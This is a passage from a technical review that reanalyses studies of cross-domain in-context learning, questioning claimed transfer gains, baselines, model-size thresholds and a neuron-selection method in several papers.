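The test is also too lenient because every gain in the tables above is the best of four runs, with one, two, three or four demonstrations. In the full results, FOLIO demonstrations chosen by embeddings gave accuracies of 86.0%, 82.7%, 80.3% and 80.7% on LogicalDeduction. The best run is 8.3 points above the zero-shot score, but the average gain is only 4.7 points.

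Taking the best of the four runs produces an apparent gain even when the demonstrations do nothing. If the runs had the same true accuracy and varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be about 2 points above the average. Scores on the same questions tend to be correlated, which makes the bias smaller, but it could still account for the whole effect of arithmetic examples on FOLIO.

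A larger problem is the baseline. Liu and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy again alongside the BM25 runs, but the published gains for BM25 subtract the zero-shot scores from the embedding runs. The two sets of scores should be nearly identical, but they aren't. Here are the gains from GSM8K demonstrations chosen by BM25, still taking the best of four runs, against each baseline:

| Target | Published gain | Gain over the BM25 runs' own zero-shot score |
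|---|---|---|
| LogicalDeduction | +7.0 | +2.7 |
| FOLIO | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| AR-LSAT | −0.9 | +5.7 |

In the BM25 runs, AR-LSAT benefits more than LogicalDeduction, reversing the earlier order. On LogicalDeduction, where the zero-shot score was 83.0%, the gains from all four sources shrink to between 1.0 and 4.0 points. On AR-LSAT, where the zero-shot score was 33.0%, every source now appears to help, by 5.6 to 8.2 points.

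Hardware batching can change a few answers even with greedy decoding, but a difference of five or six points seems too large for that. Perhaps the prompt or the answer-extraction code changed between the two sets of runs. The difference is about as large as most of the effects under study. The embedding gains are more reliable because they have matching baselines, so they are the ones to use for judging the LogicalDeduction result.

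### Why everything seems to help with ordering puzzles

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains on LogicalDeduction to larger models finding reasoning structures that the domains share. The model may instead have had a general fault on this test, such as stopping its reasoning early or giving its answer in an unreadable form, that almost any worked example would fix.

The general fault seems more likely. An ordering puzzle usually requires trying arrangements and ruling some out, which neither a GSM8K solution nor a PrOntoQA proof demonstrates. If examples helped mainly because of their structure, solved ordering puzzles should help much more than solved arithmetic problems. In the full results, LogicalDeduction's own examples reached 89.7% at best, compared with 87.0% for GSM8K and 90.0% for ProofWriter. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.6 points, so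 there is no good evidence that any source was better than another.

The second baseline supports the same conclusion. With no demonstrations, the model scored about 83% on LogicalDeduction in the BM25 runs, 5 points higher than in the embedding runs. So about half of a typical gain on this test can occur without any demonstrations.

A general fault would also be specific to a model, and the gain from borrowed demonstrations does vary widely between models. Qwen2.5-32B, which is slightly larger, gained at most 4.0 points on LogicalDeduction from such demonstrations when they were chosen by embeddings. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 88.7% without arithmetic examples to 77.0% with one GSM8K example and 65.0% with four.

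That last result complicates the explanation, though, because the choice of source did matter for Qwen3-32B. LogicalDeduction's own examples raised the model's score on that task from 86.0% to as much as 96.0%. The structure view could explain the contrast, but so could answer format, since GSM8K solutions end in a number and the puzzles need an option letter. Counting the wrong responses that gave a number or no readable answer would help decide between the two explanations.

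### Borrowed examples and the target's own

These runs with a target's own examples also show roughly how much accuracy a user loses by using examples from another domain instead. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its full results allow it for every test set except AR-LSAT.

Gemma3-27B lost little or no accuracy on LogicalDeduction when its examples came from other domains. With BM25 retrieval, those examples matched or slightly beat LogicalDeduction's own, scoring 84.0% to 87.0% compared with 84.0%. This may be because BM25 searches by shared words and finds puzzles that look almost the same but have different answers, which encourages the model to copy the wrong label.

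On FOLIO, the model scored lower with examples from other datasets. With BM25, it scored 80.4% with FOLIO's own examples, 76.5% with ProofWriter's and 72.5% with GSM8K's. Its zero-shot score was also about 72%, so GSM8K's arithmetic examples didn't help. Each figure is again the best of four runs. With only 204 questions, the 4-point gap between FOLIO's and ProofWriter's examples may be chance, but the 8-point gap between FOLIO's and GSM8K's probably isn't.

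On GSM8K, in-domain demonstrations were the worst source. Demonstrations from the logic sets left the model's accuracy at about 93%, while two GSM8K demonstrations chosen by embeddings lowered it to 84.1% and four lowered it to 80.3%. The solutions that come with GSM8K are short, and a model that already solves 93% of the problems in its own way may do worse when it imitates them. In-domain demonstrations therefore do not always set the upper limit on what demonstrations can do.

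### Choosing the examples

Liu and colleagues found that mean accuracy was 0.13 points higher with BM25 than with embeddings. Their Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of paired differences without assuming that they are normally distributed, gives $p=0.28$, so a difference at least this large would be quite common if the two methods were equally good. These results don't support their claim that BM25 gives much weaker and less stable transfer.

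They also list five directions where the methods seem to differ. When PrOntoQA examples preceded ProofWriter questions, embeddings scored 5.0 points higher on average. When ProofWriter examples preceded LogicalDeduction puzzles, BM25 scored 4.1 points higher. Among 25 directions, one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

The advantage for BM25 on LogicalDeduction is particularly doubtful because the test compares raw accuracies, and the BM25 runs already had higher zero-shot scores on those puzzles (83.0% versus 77.7% for Gemma3-27B, and 88.0% versus 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B). A 4-point advantage with demonstrations is no larger than these zero-shot gaps. Correcting for the baselines would favour embeddings on LogicalDeduction and BM25 on AR-LSAT, so the overall comparison is unresolved.

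The study also lacks a condition with randomly chosen demonstrations. If random examples did as well as either method, searching for similar ones would be wasted effort. If they did much worse, both kinds of similarity help and it matters little which one a user picks. Chatterjee and colleagues found large drops in performance with random examples, but their weak model often failed to name any option.

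### Short and long styles of reasoning

*EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of retrieval by putting the same worked examples before every question in a test. GPT-4o drafted the examples and people checked them. They came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and LogiQA, a set of questions from logic exams. Examples from each source were tested on the other and on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, using Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 4, 8 or 12 examples.

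Their main interest was in reasoning that uses fewer words. They compared plain chain of thought with three other styles:

- *Chain-of-Draft* limits each step to a few words. The hall seats problem might become "9 × 8 = 72; − 12 = 60; half = 30".
- *Sketch-of-Thought* sorts questions into types and uses a compressed template for each.
- *Skeleton-of-Thought* writes an outline first and then fills in each part.

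Transfer between neighbouring domains, such as from MATH500 to GSM8K, was generally more stable than transfer between distant ones, such as from LogiQA to CommonsenseQA. Plain chain of thought was the most stable style across domains and numbers of demonstrations, though it too became more volatile when the domains were further apart. The compressed styles were erratic. For example, Sketch-of-Thought's accuracy on CommonsenseQA dropped sharply as the number of MATH500 demonstrations rose.

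These results agree with the advantage of close domains in the six-benchmark study. But steady scores don't establish a transfer gain, because a model that ignored its demonstrations and reasoned as usual would also score about the same whatever their number or domain. Another of the team's tests makes this explanation more plausible. The team deleted, shuffled or repeated steps in demonstrations from the target's own domain, altered numbers, and swapped connectives so that "therefore" became "however". Plain chain of thought lost very little accuracy.

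The poor transfer of the compressed styles may also say more about the styles than about the domains. Qwen2.5-7B was already worse at mathematics when it used them without any demonstrations:

| Style, zero-shot | GSM8K | MATH500 | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 90.6 | 75.0 | 51.9 |
| Chain-of-Draft | 64.8 | 14.8 | 49.8 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 72.0 | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| Skeleton-of-Thought | 70.1 | 46.2 | 46.5 |

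Chain-of-Draft used an average of 46 tokens (words or pieces of words) per math problem in GSM8K, compared with 293 for plain chain of thought. It scored about 26 points lower than plain chain of thought on GSM8K, but only 2 points lower on LogiQA, a logic benchmark. A logic demonstration in this style could therefore lead to bad arithmetic simply because the model copies its brevity.

Skeleton-of-Thought, by contrast, started far below plain chain of thought when LogiQA demonstrations preceded MATH500 problems, but it improved substantially as the number of demonstrations increased. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning a transferable reasoning structure. It may equally be learning the unusual layout of an outline followed by details, as the format view would predict. Testing demonstrations with the same layout but scrambled reasoning would help distinguish between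 these explanations.

### Rewriting the source examples

If borrowed demonstrations hurt performance because they have the wrong labels or layout, one remedy is to convert them first. *In-Context Transfer Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite solved examples of one task as solved examples of another.

Suppose the source task is answering questions about a sentence, and the target task is deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A source example might contain the sentence "The ferry leaves Oban at nine", the question "When does the ferry leave?" and the answer "nine". The rewritten example would keep the sentence and the question but change the answer to "yes", meaning that the sentence answers the question. The facts come from a human-checked example, so the model needs to generate fewer of them itself.

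The method first selects source examples close to the target. It represents the examples and the task descriptions as vectors and compares them using the Wasserstein distance $W$, which measures how far one collection of points must move to match another. It then looks for a selection that minimises

$$\sum_i\frac{N_i}{N}\Big(6\,W(\hat\mu_i,x_T)+W(x_i,x_T)\Big).$$

Here $N_i$ of the $N$ selected examples come from source task $i$, $\hat\mu_i$ is their distribution, and $x_i$ and $x_T$ are the descriptions of the source and target tasks. The first term favours examples that are close to the target's description, and the second favours source tasks with a similar description. This objective derives from a theorem that bounds a predictor's error on a target by its error on the source plus the distance between them:

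$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+W(\hat\mu_S,\hat\mu_T)+\text{a small sampling term}.$$

A theorem about a single fixed predictor applies to rewritten prompts only by loose analogy, so the evidence for the method has to come from its results.

After the selection, a language model writes the new version from both task descriptions, a source example and one human-labelled example of the target. It then checks each result and discards any that don't fit the target task. A second selection picks the final pool, from which BM25 chooses three demonstrations for each question.

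Wang and colleagues tested this on Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, with 756 tasks as possible sources and 116 as targets. They tested GPT-4o on only 12 of the targets because of the cost. In the table, "overlap" is the Rouge-L score, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer, and "exact" is the percentage of answers identical to the reference.

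| Demonstrations | Llama 3.1 8B, overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, exact | GPT-4o, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| Source examples, unchanged | 48.8 | 35.6 | 44.6 |
| One human-labelled target example | 54.7 | 39.7 | 49.4 |
| Target examples written from scratch | 57.8 | 41.9 | 49.7 |
| Source examples, rewritten | 60.3 | 44.0 | 51.8 |

Direct reuse made both models worse overall, even though the source examples came from the 16 tasks most similar to each target. Llama's overlap score fell from 46.6 to 32.6 on text-rewriting tasks but rose from 57.2 to 62.7 on dialogue tasks. In this collection, two tasks can have nearly the same subject but need very different outputs, so choosing similar tasks does little to stop a model from copying the wrong kind of answer.

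Rewriting the source examples turned a loss of 3.2 points in overlap into a gain of 8.3, but only 2.5 points of that gain came from starting with source examples. A single target example accounts for 2.7 points, and examples that the model wrote from scratch add another 3.1. On dialogue and extraction tasks, Llama did slightly better with the examples written from scratch than with the rewritten ones.

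The method hasn't been tested on domains as far apart as arithmetic and formal logic. Turning the hall seats problem into something like the Iris problem would mean replacing the numbers with rules and the calculation with a deduction, while keeping the chain of three steps. Little of the human-checked content would remain. If the result helped, that would be good evidence for the structure view, because the two problems would share little besides the chain.

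### Labelling examples from the target

Chatterjee and colleagues start with unsolved questions from the target task, rather than converting solved examples from another task. The model answers these questions with the help of demonstrations from another task. The questions and the model's answers, known as pseudo-labels, then serve as target-domain demonstrations in later prompts.

This is useful when questions are plentiful and expert answers are expensive. For example, a law firm may have hundreds of old queries but no time to write expert answers to them. The final prompt also matches the target task's subject matter and layout, so it contains no labels from another task for the model to copy. The borrowed demonstrations can still lead to wrong pseudo-labels in the first stage, but a person can check a few dozen of these before anyone relies on them.

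The main risk is that errors in the model's pseudo-labels carry over into its later predictions. If 80% of the pseudo-labels are correct and errors are independent, three demonstrations will all be correct only about half the time ($0.8^3\approx0.51$). The harm from wrong labels depends on how closely the model follows its demonstrations, and the experiments with random labels have given conflicting results on this.

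Written reasoning makes checking harder. On a test such as FOLIO, where guesses are often right, a correct label is weak evidence that the reasoning before it is sound. The Zelda answer had the right label but contained a fallacy, and using it as a pseudo-labelled demonstration would have put that fallacy in the prompt for the next question.

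## Model size and the number of examples

An example from another domain that helps a large model may make a small one perform worse. Liu and colleagues claim to have found an "example absorption threshold", a model size above which demonstrations from other domains reliably help and below which they often do harm. Within one family of models they tested, the larger models do benefit more. But their results don't identify a threshold, and in two other studies the stronger models often gained less.

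### Three sizes of Gemma 3

The best support for the claim comes from Gemma 3, which the team tested at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The PrOntoQA column below covers all three retrieval methods, and the last two columns cover only embedding retrieval. Each gain is the best of four runs, which used one to four demonstrations.

| Size | Gain on PrOntoQA from GSM8K examples | Source-target pairs with a loss, out of 25 | Average gain over the 25 pairs |
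|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | −6.0 to −5.8 | 13 | −0.2 |
| 12B | −0.2 to +1.4 | 10 | +1.3 |
| 27B | −0.8 to 0.0 | 5 | +3.1 |

The average gain clearly rises with model size, by about 1.6 points from 4B to 12B and by 1.8 from 12B to 27B. The increase looks gradual, but three sizes are too few to rule out a sudden jump. On PrOntoQA, both larger models already scored 98.2% zero-shot, so the results can show only that arithmetic examples stop lowering accuracy.

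Taking the best of four runs understates how much examples from another domain can lower the small model's accuracy. With four GSM8K examples chosen by embeddings, the 4B model's accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 92.6% to 78.2%, while the 27B model's fell from 98.2% to 97.4%.

The largest losses are on LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles. When BM25 chose the examples, the 4B model's accuracy fell by 19.3 to 19.7 points with examples from PrOntoQA, FOLIO or ProofWriter. One GSM8K example seems to have done no harm, but with three, accuracy was 39.7%, down from 58.7% zero-shot in the same set of runs.

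When BM25 chose the examples, the 4B model's accuracy on LogicalDeduction fell as much with solved ordering puzzles from LogicalDeduction itself as with examples from another domain. The drop therefore doesn't show that the small model couldn't transfer reasoning between domains. With the LogicalDeduction puzzles, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 42.3% at best. With embedding retrieval, one such puzzle raised accuracy from 61.3% to 65.0%, and even the worst run with examples from another domain lost less than 8 points. The large drop occurred only in the BM25 runs, whose zero-shot scores also differ from those of the embedding runs, and one fault may explain both the drop and the mismatch.

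Whatever the fault was, it affected the 27B model much less than the 4B model. Four GSM8K examples chosen by BM25 lowered the 27B model's score on the puzzles from 83.0% to 80.7%, and the 4B model's from 58.7% to 44.7%. Larger models may therefore be more robust to awkward prompts in general, which is a weaker claim than saying they learn reasoning from other domains.

### A weak correlation

Liu and colleagues also offer a statistical test. For each combination of model, source and target, they measure how steadily accuracy rises with the number of examples, using Spearman's rank correlation:

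$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, and $d_i$ is the difference between a run's rank by number of examples and its rank by accuracy. A value of 1 means every added example raised accuracy, and −1 means each one lowered it.

This measure does not reflect the size of the gains. A model that scores 70.0%, 70.1%, 70.2% and 70.3% with one to four examples gets a perfect 1. Gemma3-27B gets −0.8 on LogicalDeduction with FOLIO examples, although all four of its scores beat its zero-shot score. With only four runs, a random order would also give 0.8 or more one time in six.

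The correlation between model size and this measure of steadiness is 0.208, so size accounts for about 4% (0.208²) of the variance in ranks. The reported p-value of 0.00015 implies roughly 320 combinations, but these come from only twelve models. They are therefore far from independent, and the p-value overstates the evidence. Even a strong correlation would show only that steadiness tends to rise with size, not that anything special happens at a particular size.

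"Task complexity" has a stronger correlation with steadiness, at −0.386, which accounts for about 15% of the variance. The team defines it as the number of answer options in the source multiplied by the number in the target, so PrOntoQA examples before a FOLIO question score 2 × 3 = 6. This seems to measure answer format more than difficulty. It is also unclear what value GSM8K should get, since it has no answer options.

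The team also describes the threshold in two ways, as a property of the model in one summary and as something that "source–target transfer" exceeds in the next. The second description is nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that more examples help where examples help.

### Larger models that lost more

The full results include a family in which the trend runs the other way. These are the scores of three Qwen2.5 models on ProofWriter, with GSM8K examples chosen by embeddings:

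| Model | Zero-shot | Four GSM8K examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 65.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.7 | 59.7 | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.7 | 59.3 | −11.4 |

The pattern is not specific to one retrieval method. With four examples chosen by BM25, the 7B model again gained 2.5 points and the 14B model lost 8.5. If there were a threshold at around 12 billion parameters, the 14B model should have gained and the 7B model should have lost.

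Qwen3 deserves less weight as a counterexample, although it looks even stronger. After GSM8K examples, Qwen3-32B had the large drop on LogicalDeduction described earlier, while Qwen3-4B stayed at about 96% and Qwen3-14B at 98% or higher. But the 32B model was already 10 points behind the 14B model with no examples, which suggests a problem with its output, such as reaching the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

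### The opposite trend

Chatterjee and colleagues found that examples borrowed from other tasks helped weaker models most. The relative gains they report exaggerate the difference between weaker and stronger models, so the table also gives the results in other units, averaged over all 50 pairs of tasks.

| | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 18.4 | 47.5 | 69.8 |
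| Relative gain | 107% | 18.6% | 3.2% |
| Gain in points | 19.7 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Share of zero-shot errors removed | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| Gain in points, legal answers only | −0.3 | +2.3 | not tested |

The first gain is 33 times the last in relative terms, but only about 3 times the last when measured by the share of errors removed. When only legal answers were allowed (bottom row), the order of the gains reversed, so most of the apparent advantage for weak models came from their failure to give usable answers without an example.

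GPT-3.5's small gain comes entirely from one target, the financial news sentences, where its average score rose from 57.5% to 73.4%. On the other four targets, borrowed examples lowered its accuracy by an average of about 1.2 points.

The models in the comparison also differ in training, since GPT-3.5 had been trained to follow instructions and the two LLaMA models had not. At 7 billion parameters, instruction training alone turned the average gain of 19.7 points into a loss of 4.5. A difference that large could easily hide any effect of size.

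Yan and colleagues always used two examples, and all their models had instruction training or something similar. Averaging their four transfer directions gives gains of 1.1 points for Gemma 3 12B and 0.5 for 27B. For Qwen3, the gains were 1.5 points at 8B, 0.8 at 14B and 0.7 at 32B. Qwen2.5 gained the most at 14B, with 1.4 points, compared with 0.5 at 7B and 0.4 at 32B.

This is partly because every model except Llama 3.1 8B already scored about 90% or more zero-shot in three of the four directions, which left little room to improve. On FOLIO there was plenty of room, but GSM8K examples still raised Gemma 3 27B's score by only 1.0 point, compared with 4.5 points for the 12B model.

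Liu and colleagues tested the same two models in the same direction and found the reverse. The 12B model's score changed by −2.0 to 0 points, while the 27B model gained 0.5 to 2.5. Different zero-shot scores may explain this, since the 12B model scored 61.0% on FOLIO in Yan's experiments and about 72% in Liu's. Even after its 4.5-point gain, the model in Yan's experiments was well below Liu's zero-shot score. The gain seems to depend less on the model's size than on how poorly it scored with a particular prompt before examples were added.

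### Why larger models might use examples differently

Model size may still matter. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues tested whether models would follow examples that contradict what they learned in training. In one experiment, they flipped every label in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would do worse than random guessing.

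Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If $a$ is a model's accuracy with ordinary labels and $f$ the share of questions on which it reverses its answer, its accuracy with flipped labels should be

$$(1-f)\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a=0.903$ and the result to 0.225 gives $f\approx0.84$, so the model followed the examples about five times out of six.

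A second experiment replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so models could only learn what each label meant from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and extra examples helped the large ones more. This fits the distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one from the prompt, and suggests that larger models are better at learning new tasks.

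The model size at which this ability appeared varied with the task. Among Google's PaLM models, accuracy on detecting hate speech jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Accuracy on judging whether one sentence implies another was still near chance at 62 billion and rose well above it only at 540 billion. These results make it unlikely that the ability appears at the same size for every pair of source and target domains.

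Training also affects how models use examples. When the labels were flipped, the accuracy of GPT-3's largest version, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance, so Jerry Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models. Instruction training made PaLM better at learning the nonsense labels "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. The 8B version gained 9.6 points on the nonsense labels and nearly matched an untuned model almost eight times its size.

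*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training can restore the ability to follow flipped labels, which models lost in instruction training. Symbol tuning trains a model on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the model has to infer their meaning from the prompt. Afterwards, models of every size tested were much better at this, although the training had included no flipped labels.

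*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* later reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for small models, but this is weak evidence that they cannot learn flipped labels at all. The paper defines an override as an answer that matches both the true label and the flipped one. On a task with two labels, those always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model. The results on film reviews are more informative. About 52% of answers matched the flipped labels, which is close to chance, so the examples had weakened the models' usual judgments without replacing them.

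Following examples closely can help or hurt transfer between domains. In the flipped-label test, the model should copy everything the examples show. But when a model answers a logic question after seeing an arithmetic example, it should copy the habit of working in steps and ignore the numbers, the subject and the form of the answer. A larger model may be better at picking up both the useful part and the rest. If so, larger models should respond more strongly to examples from another domain, with either larger gains or larger losses. The Qwen2.5 results on ProofWriter would fit the second possibility.

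### One example or several

Liu and colleagues say that Gemma3-27B consistently improved with more examples wherever transfer was positive. Their full results are more mixed. These are its scores with examples chosen by embeddings:

| Source and target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA to LogicalDeduction | 77.7 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| ProofWriter to LogicalDeduction | 77.7 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
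| FOLIO to LogicalDeduction | 77.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| PrOntoQA to ProofWriter | 77.3 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| LogicalDeduction to AR-LSAT | 40.0 | 37.4 | 42.6 | 40.0 | 43.9 |

In the first four rows, the first example produced more than half of the best gain, and usually much more. On FOLIO, four examples scored 1.0 to 1.9 points lower than one, whichever other domain they came from. Any one of these differences could be chance, but they show no sign of steady improvement as examples are added.

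Extra examples hurt small models more than large ones. As the number of GSM8K examples rose from one to four, Gemma3-4B's score on LogicalDeduction fell from 63.0% to 61.0%, 59.3% and 55.0%. A user with a small model would do better to start with one example from another domain than with four.

Chatterjee and colleagues found similar results with LLaMA-2 7B. Accuracy levelled off after one source example, then fell on some targets. Mixing sources didn't help either. Four examples from the best source for each target averaged 47.8%, as did one example from each of the four best sources. Four randomly chosen sources gave 44.6%.

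With examples from the target task, by contrast, accuracy on most targets kept rising as the team added more pseudo-labelled examples, even though some of the labels were wrong. LLaMA-2 7B averaged 48.5% with eight pseudo-labelled examples, compared with 47.6% with eight examples that had correct human labels.

The format view explains this contrast well. One example from another domain is enough to show that a short answer should follow the question. A second adds nothing new about the format, but it gives the model more labels from the other domain to copy. The model can still learn something about the task itself from further examples in the target domain.

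Another of the team's experiments points the same way. They gave each model one human-labelled example from the target, then added one from another task:

| Model | Target example alone | With a borrowed example added |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 65.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 |

The right-hand column averages over ten source tasks. Chatterjee and colleagues emphasise that for nearly every target task, at least one source improved the score, but the best of ten will often look good by chance. Once the prompt contained one example of the target task, adding an example from a source task didn't improve the score on average. The average is the relevant figure for someone who doesn't know in advance which source is best.

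Liu and colleagues tested at most four examples from another domain, and Yan and colleagues at most two, but current models can take hundreds. A long run of arithmetic solutions might teach a model a general habit that four cannot, or it might lead the model to answer a logic question in the wrong format. Testing this would require comparing prompts containing hundreds of examples from another domain with equally long prompts from the target domain, on models that already answer in the right format.

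## Whether domains share internal mechanisms

Accuracy scores have not settled which view of examples is right, so some researchers have studied models' internal mechanisms. If solved arithmetic problems help with logic because the two domains share reasoning structure, a model should use some of the same mechanisms for both. Most of the shared mechanisms found so far either serve nearly every task or handle different formats of one task. There is little evidence of mechanisms shared specifically by arithmetic and logic.

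A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Between layers, each token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's state. Researchers use "neuron" both for one number in the hidden state and for one unit in the feed-forward block. A neuron's value on a given text is its activation. Researchers ablate (or prune) a neuron by overwriting its activation, for instance with zero, to see what the model then does worse.

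Finding neurons that are active in both arithmetic and logic proves little, because neurons that handle commas and word order are active in both too. It would be more telling if ablating neurons that matter for arithmetic hurt logic more than it hurt unrelated tasks. Even then, the neurons might have nothing to do with how demonstrations help. To test that, a researcher would have to measure the transfer gain with the neurons intact and with them ablated:

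$$\text{role in transfer}=\text{gain}_{\text{intact}}-\text{gain}_{\text{ablated}}.$$

Suppose arithmetic demonstrations raise accuracy on logic questions from 60% to 65%. If ablating a set of neurons lowers both scores by 10 points, to 50% and 55%, the neurons matter for logic but not for transfer. If accuracy after ablation is 60% with or without the demonstrations, the transfer depended on those neurons. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for arithmetic and logic.

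### Domain-invariant neurons

Yan and colleagues come closest to the question. They looked for "domain-invariant neurons", meaning dimensions of the hidden state that behave alike in both domains, and used them to choose demonstrations. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on solved source problems and unsolved target questions, and average each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text.
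2. Pool the texts from both domains and calculate each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Standardise the neuron's mean in each domain, $m_S$ for the source and $m_T$ for the target: $z_S=(m_S-\mu)/\sigma$ and $z_T=(m_T-\mu)/\sigma$.
4. Keep the neurons whose two scores are both above a threshold $\tau$ or both below $-\tau$. If too many pass, keep those with the largest $|z_S|+|z_T|$.
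5. For each new question, find the two source problems whose activations on these neurons are most similar to the question's, with a penalty for choosing two that resemble each other.

Step 4 can't work as printed. If a share $w$ of the pooled texts comes from the source, then $\mu=w\,m_S+(1-w)\,m_T$, and the scores become

$$z_S=(1-w)\,\frac{m_S-m_T}{\sigma},\qquad z_T=-w\,\frac{m_S-m_T}{\sigma}.$$

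A neuron's scores in the two domains always have opposite signs, unless both are zero, so no neuron can pass a positive threshold in both. For example, with equal samples, means of 0.8 and 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the pooled mean is 0.6 and the scores are +0.2 and −0.2.

The tie-break has a problem too. The sum $|z_S|+|z_T|$ equals $|m_S-m_T|/\sigma$, which is largest for the neurons that differ most between the domains.

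The team did retrieve demonstrations, so its code presumably departs from the printed rule. If the code skips the threshold and uses only the ranking, the "invariant" neurons are the most domain-specific ones. If it standardises each neuron against the others in its layer, it selects those with extreme activations in both domains. Language models have a few hidden-state dimensions with extreme values on almost any text, so that version could select neurons unrelated to reasoning.

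### What pruning shows

The main evidence that these neurons matter is a pruning experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. It measured perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a text harder to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

At the sixth layer from the end, pruning the selected neurons raised perplexity on source-domain text by 7.99%. Pruning the same number of random neurons raised it by 0.07% on average over 300 trials.

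The reported p-value of 0.0332 matches the usual formula if 9 of the 300 random sets did at least as much damage, since $(9+1)/(300+1)=0.0332$. Those nine sets alone would bring the random average to about 0.24%, so if the p-value and the reported average are both right, the other sets must have lowered perplexity slightly. A few crucial dimensions may account for most of the damage, and some random sets may include them by chance.

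Higher perplexity doesn't show that the neurons play a role in transfer. Perplexity covers every token, including names and punctuation, so pruning neurons that the model needs for ordinary English would raise it on both arithmetic and logic. The experiment also didn't measure whether pruning reduced the benefit of borrowed demonstrations. Text that involves no reasoning, such as recipes, would have been a useful control. If perplexity rose just as much there, the neurons would be general-purpose.

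The retrieval results don't show that the neurons play a role in transfer either, because the method uses them only as a search index. On FOLIO, the selected neurons beat random ones by 1.5 to 3.3 points, which suggests that they are a better index, but an index can work by matching length or vocabulary. In the Zelda case, the search returned a problem with a different structure from the question.

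The team marks that advantage as significant on all four models, apparently based on repeated runs with different random seeds. Such a test accounts for randomness in how the model samples its answers, but not for the choice of questions. The team lists 500 FOLIO test questions. With that many questions in each of two separate samples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 3 points at 62% accuracy and 2 points at 85%. The team also chose the number of neurons and the layers by comparing accuracy across settings. If it used the test questions for this, the selected neurons had an unfair advantage.

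### Where the retrieval gains come from

Yan and colleagues report average gains over zero-shot prompting of 0.4 to 2.0 points, depending on the model. Some printed averages don't match the individual scores, which give a range of 0.4 to 1.7. Averaging over the nine models instead shows that most of the benefit comes from a single direction:

| Source and target | Average gain | Largest gain | Models that gained |
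|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K to FOLIO | +2.7 | +7.0 | 9 of 9 |
| GSM8K to PrOntoQA | +0.6 | +3.0 | 5 of 9 |
| FOLIO to GSM8K | +0.3 | +1.3 | 5 of 9 |
| PrOntoQA to GSM8K | +0.1 | +0.7 | 5 of 9 |

The gains on GSM8K are too small to interpret. The two columns of zero-shot scores should be identical but differ by up to 1.2 points, and only one gain is larger than that. For both 32B models, however, the columns agree to the decimal even when the demonstrations come from different sources, which is also odd.

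The comparison with other retrieval methods has a more serious fault, because two of the baselines, X-ICL and Set-BSR, have identical published scores in all 36 combinations of model and direction. X-ICL adds explanations written by a language model to the demonstrations, while Set-BSR picks examples that together cover the content of the question. A coincidence is very unlikely, so at least one set of scores was probably copied by mistake, and the claim to beat the best existing methods by 1.8% is unreliable.

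The team suggests that larger models gain less because they already represent the two domains in partly similar ways, but those models also had less room to improve.

### Similar task descriptions

To predict which source task would help a target task most, Chatterjee and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 on short descriptions of the tasks and compared the final-layer activations. In 80% of cases, the source whose activations were most similar to the target's also helped most. With ten sources to choose from, random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

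Choosing a source task of the same type as the target works about as well as comparing activations. Four of the five targets are multiple-choice tests, and the best source for each was another multiple-choice test, on both the 7B and the 13B model. For classifying sentiment in financial news, the best source on the 7B model was classifying sentiment in film reviews. The descriptions of multiple-choice tasks also share much of their wording, so similar activations may reflect little more than a shared answer format. None of the tasks involved arithmetic or formal logic.

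The team repeated the comparison at every layer of the 7B model, correlating the similarity of two tasks' descriptions with the gain from using one task as a source for the other. The correlations were high in the earliest layers, low in the middle and higher again towards the end. For the financial sentences, they rose only after layer 28 of 32. The team concludes that information passes between tasks in the later layers, at a depth that varies with the target task.

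Each correlation uses only ten source tasks, so it would have to exceed about 0.65 to pass the usual 5% test. The team also calculated a correlation for every layer and target. The gains came mostly from getting the model to give usable answers, so the U-shape may show where the model represents the form of an answer rather than where it reasons.

### Vectors that carry a task

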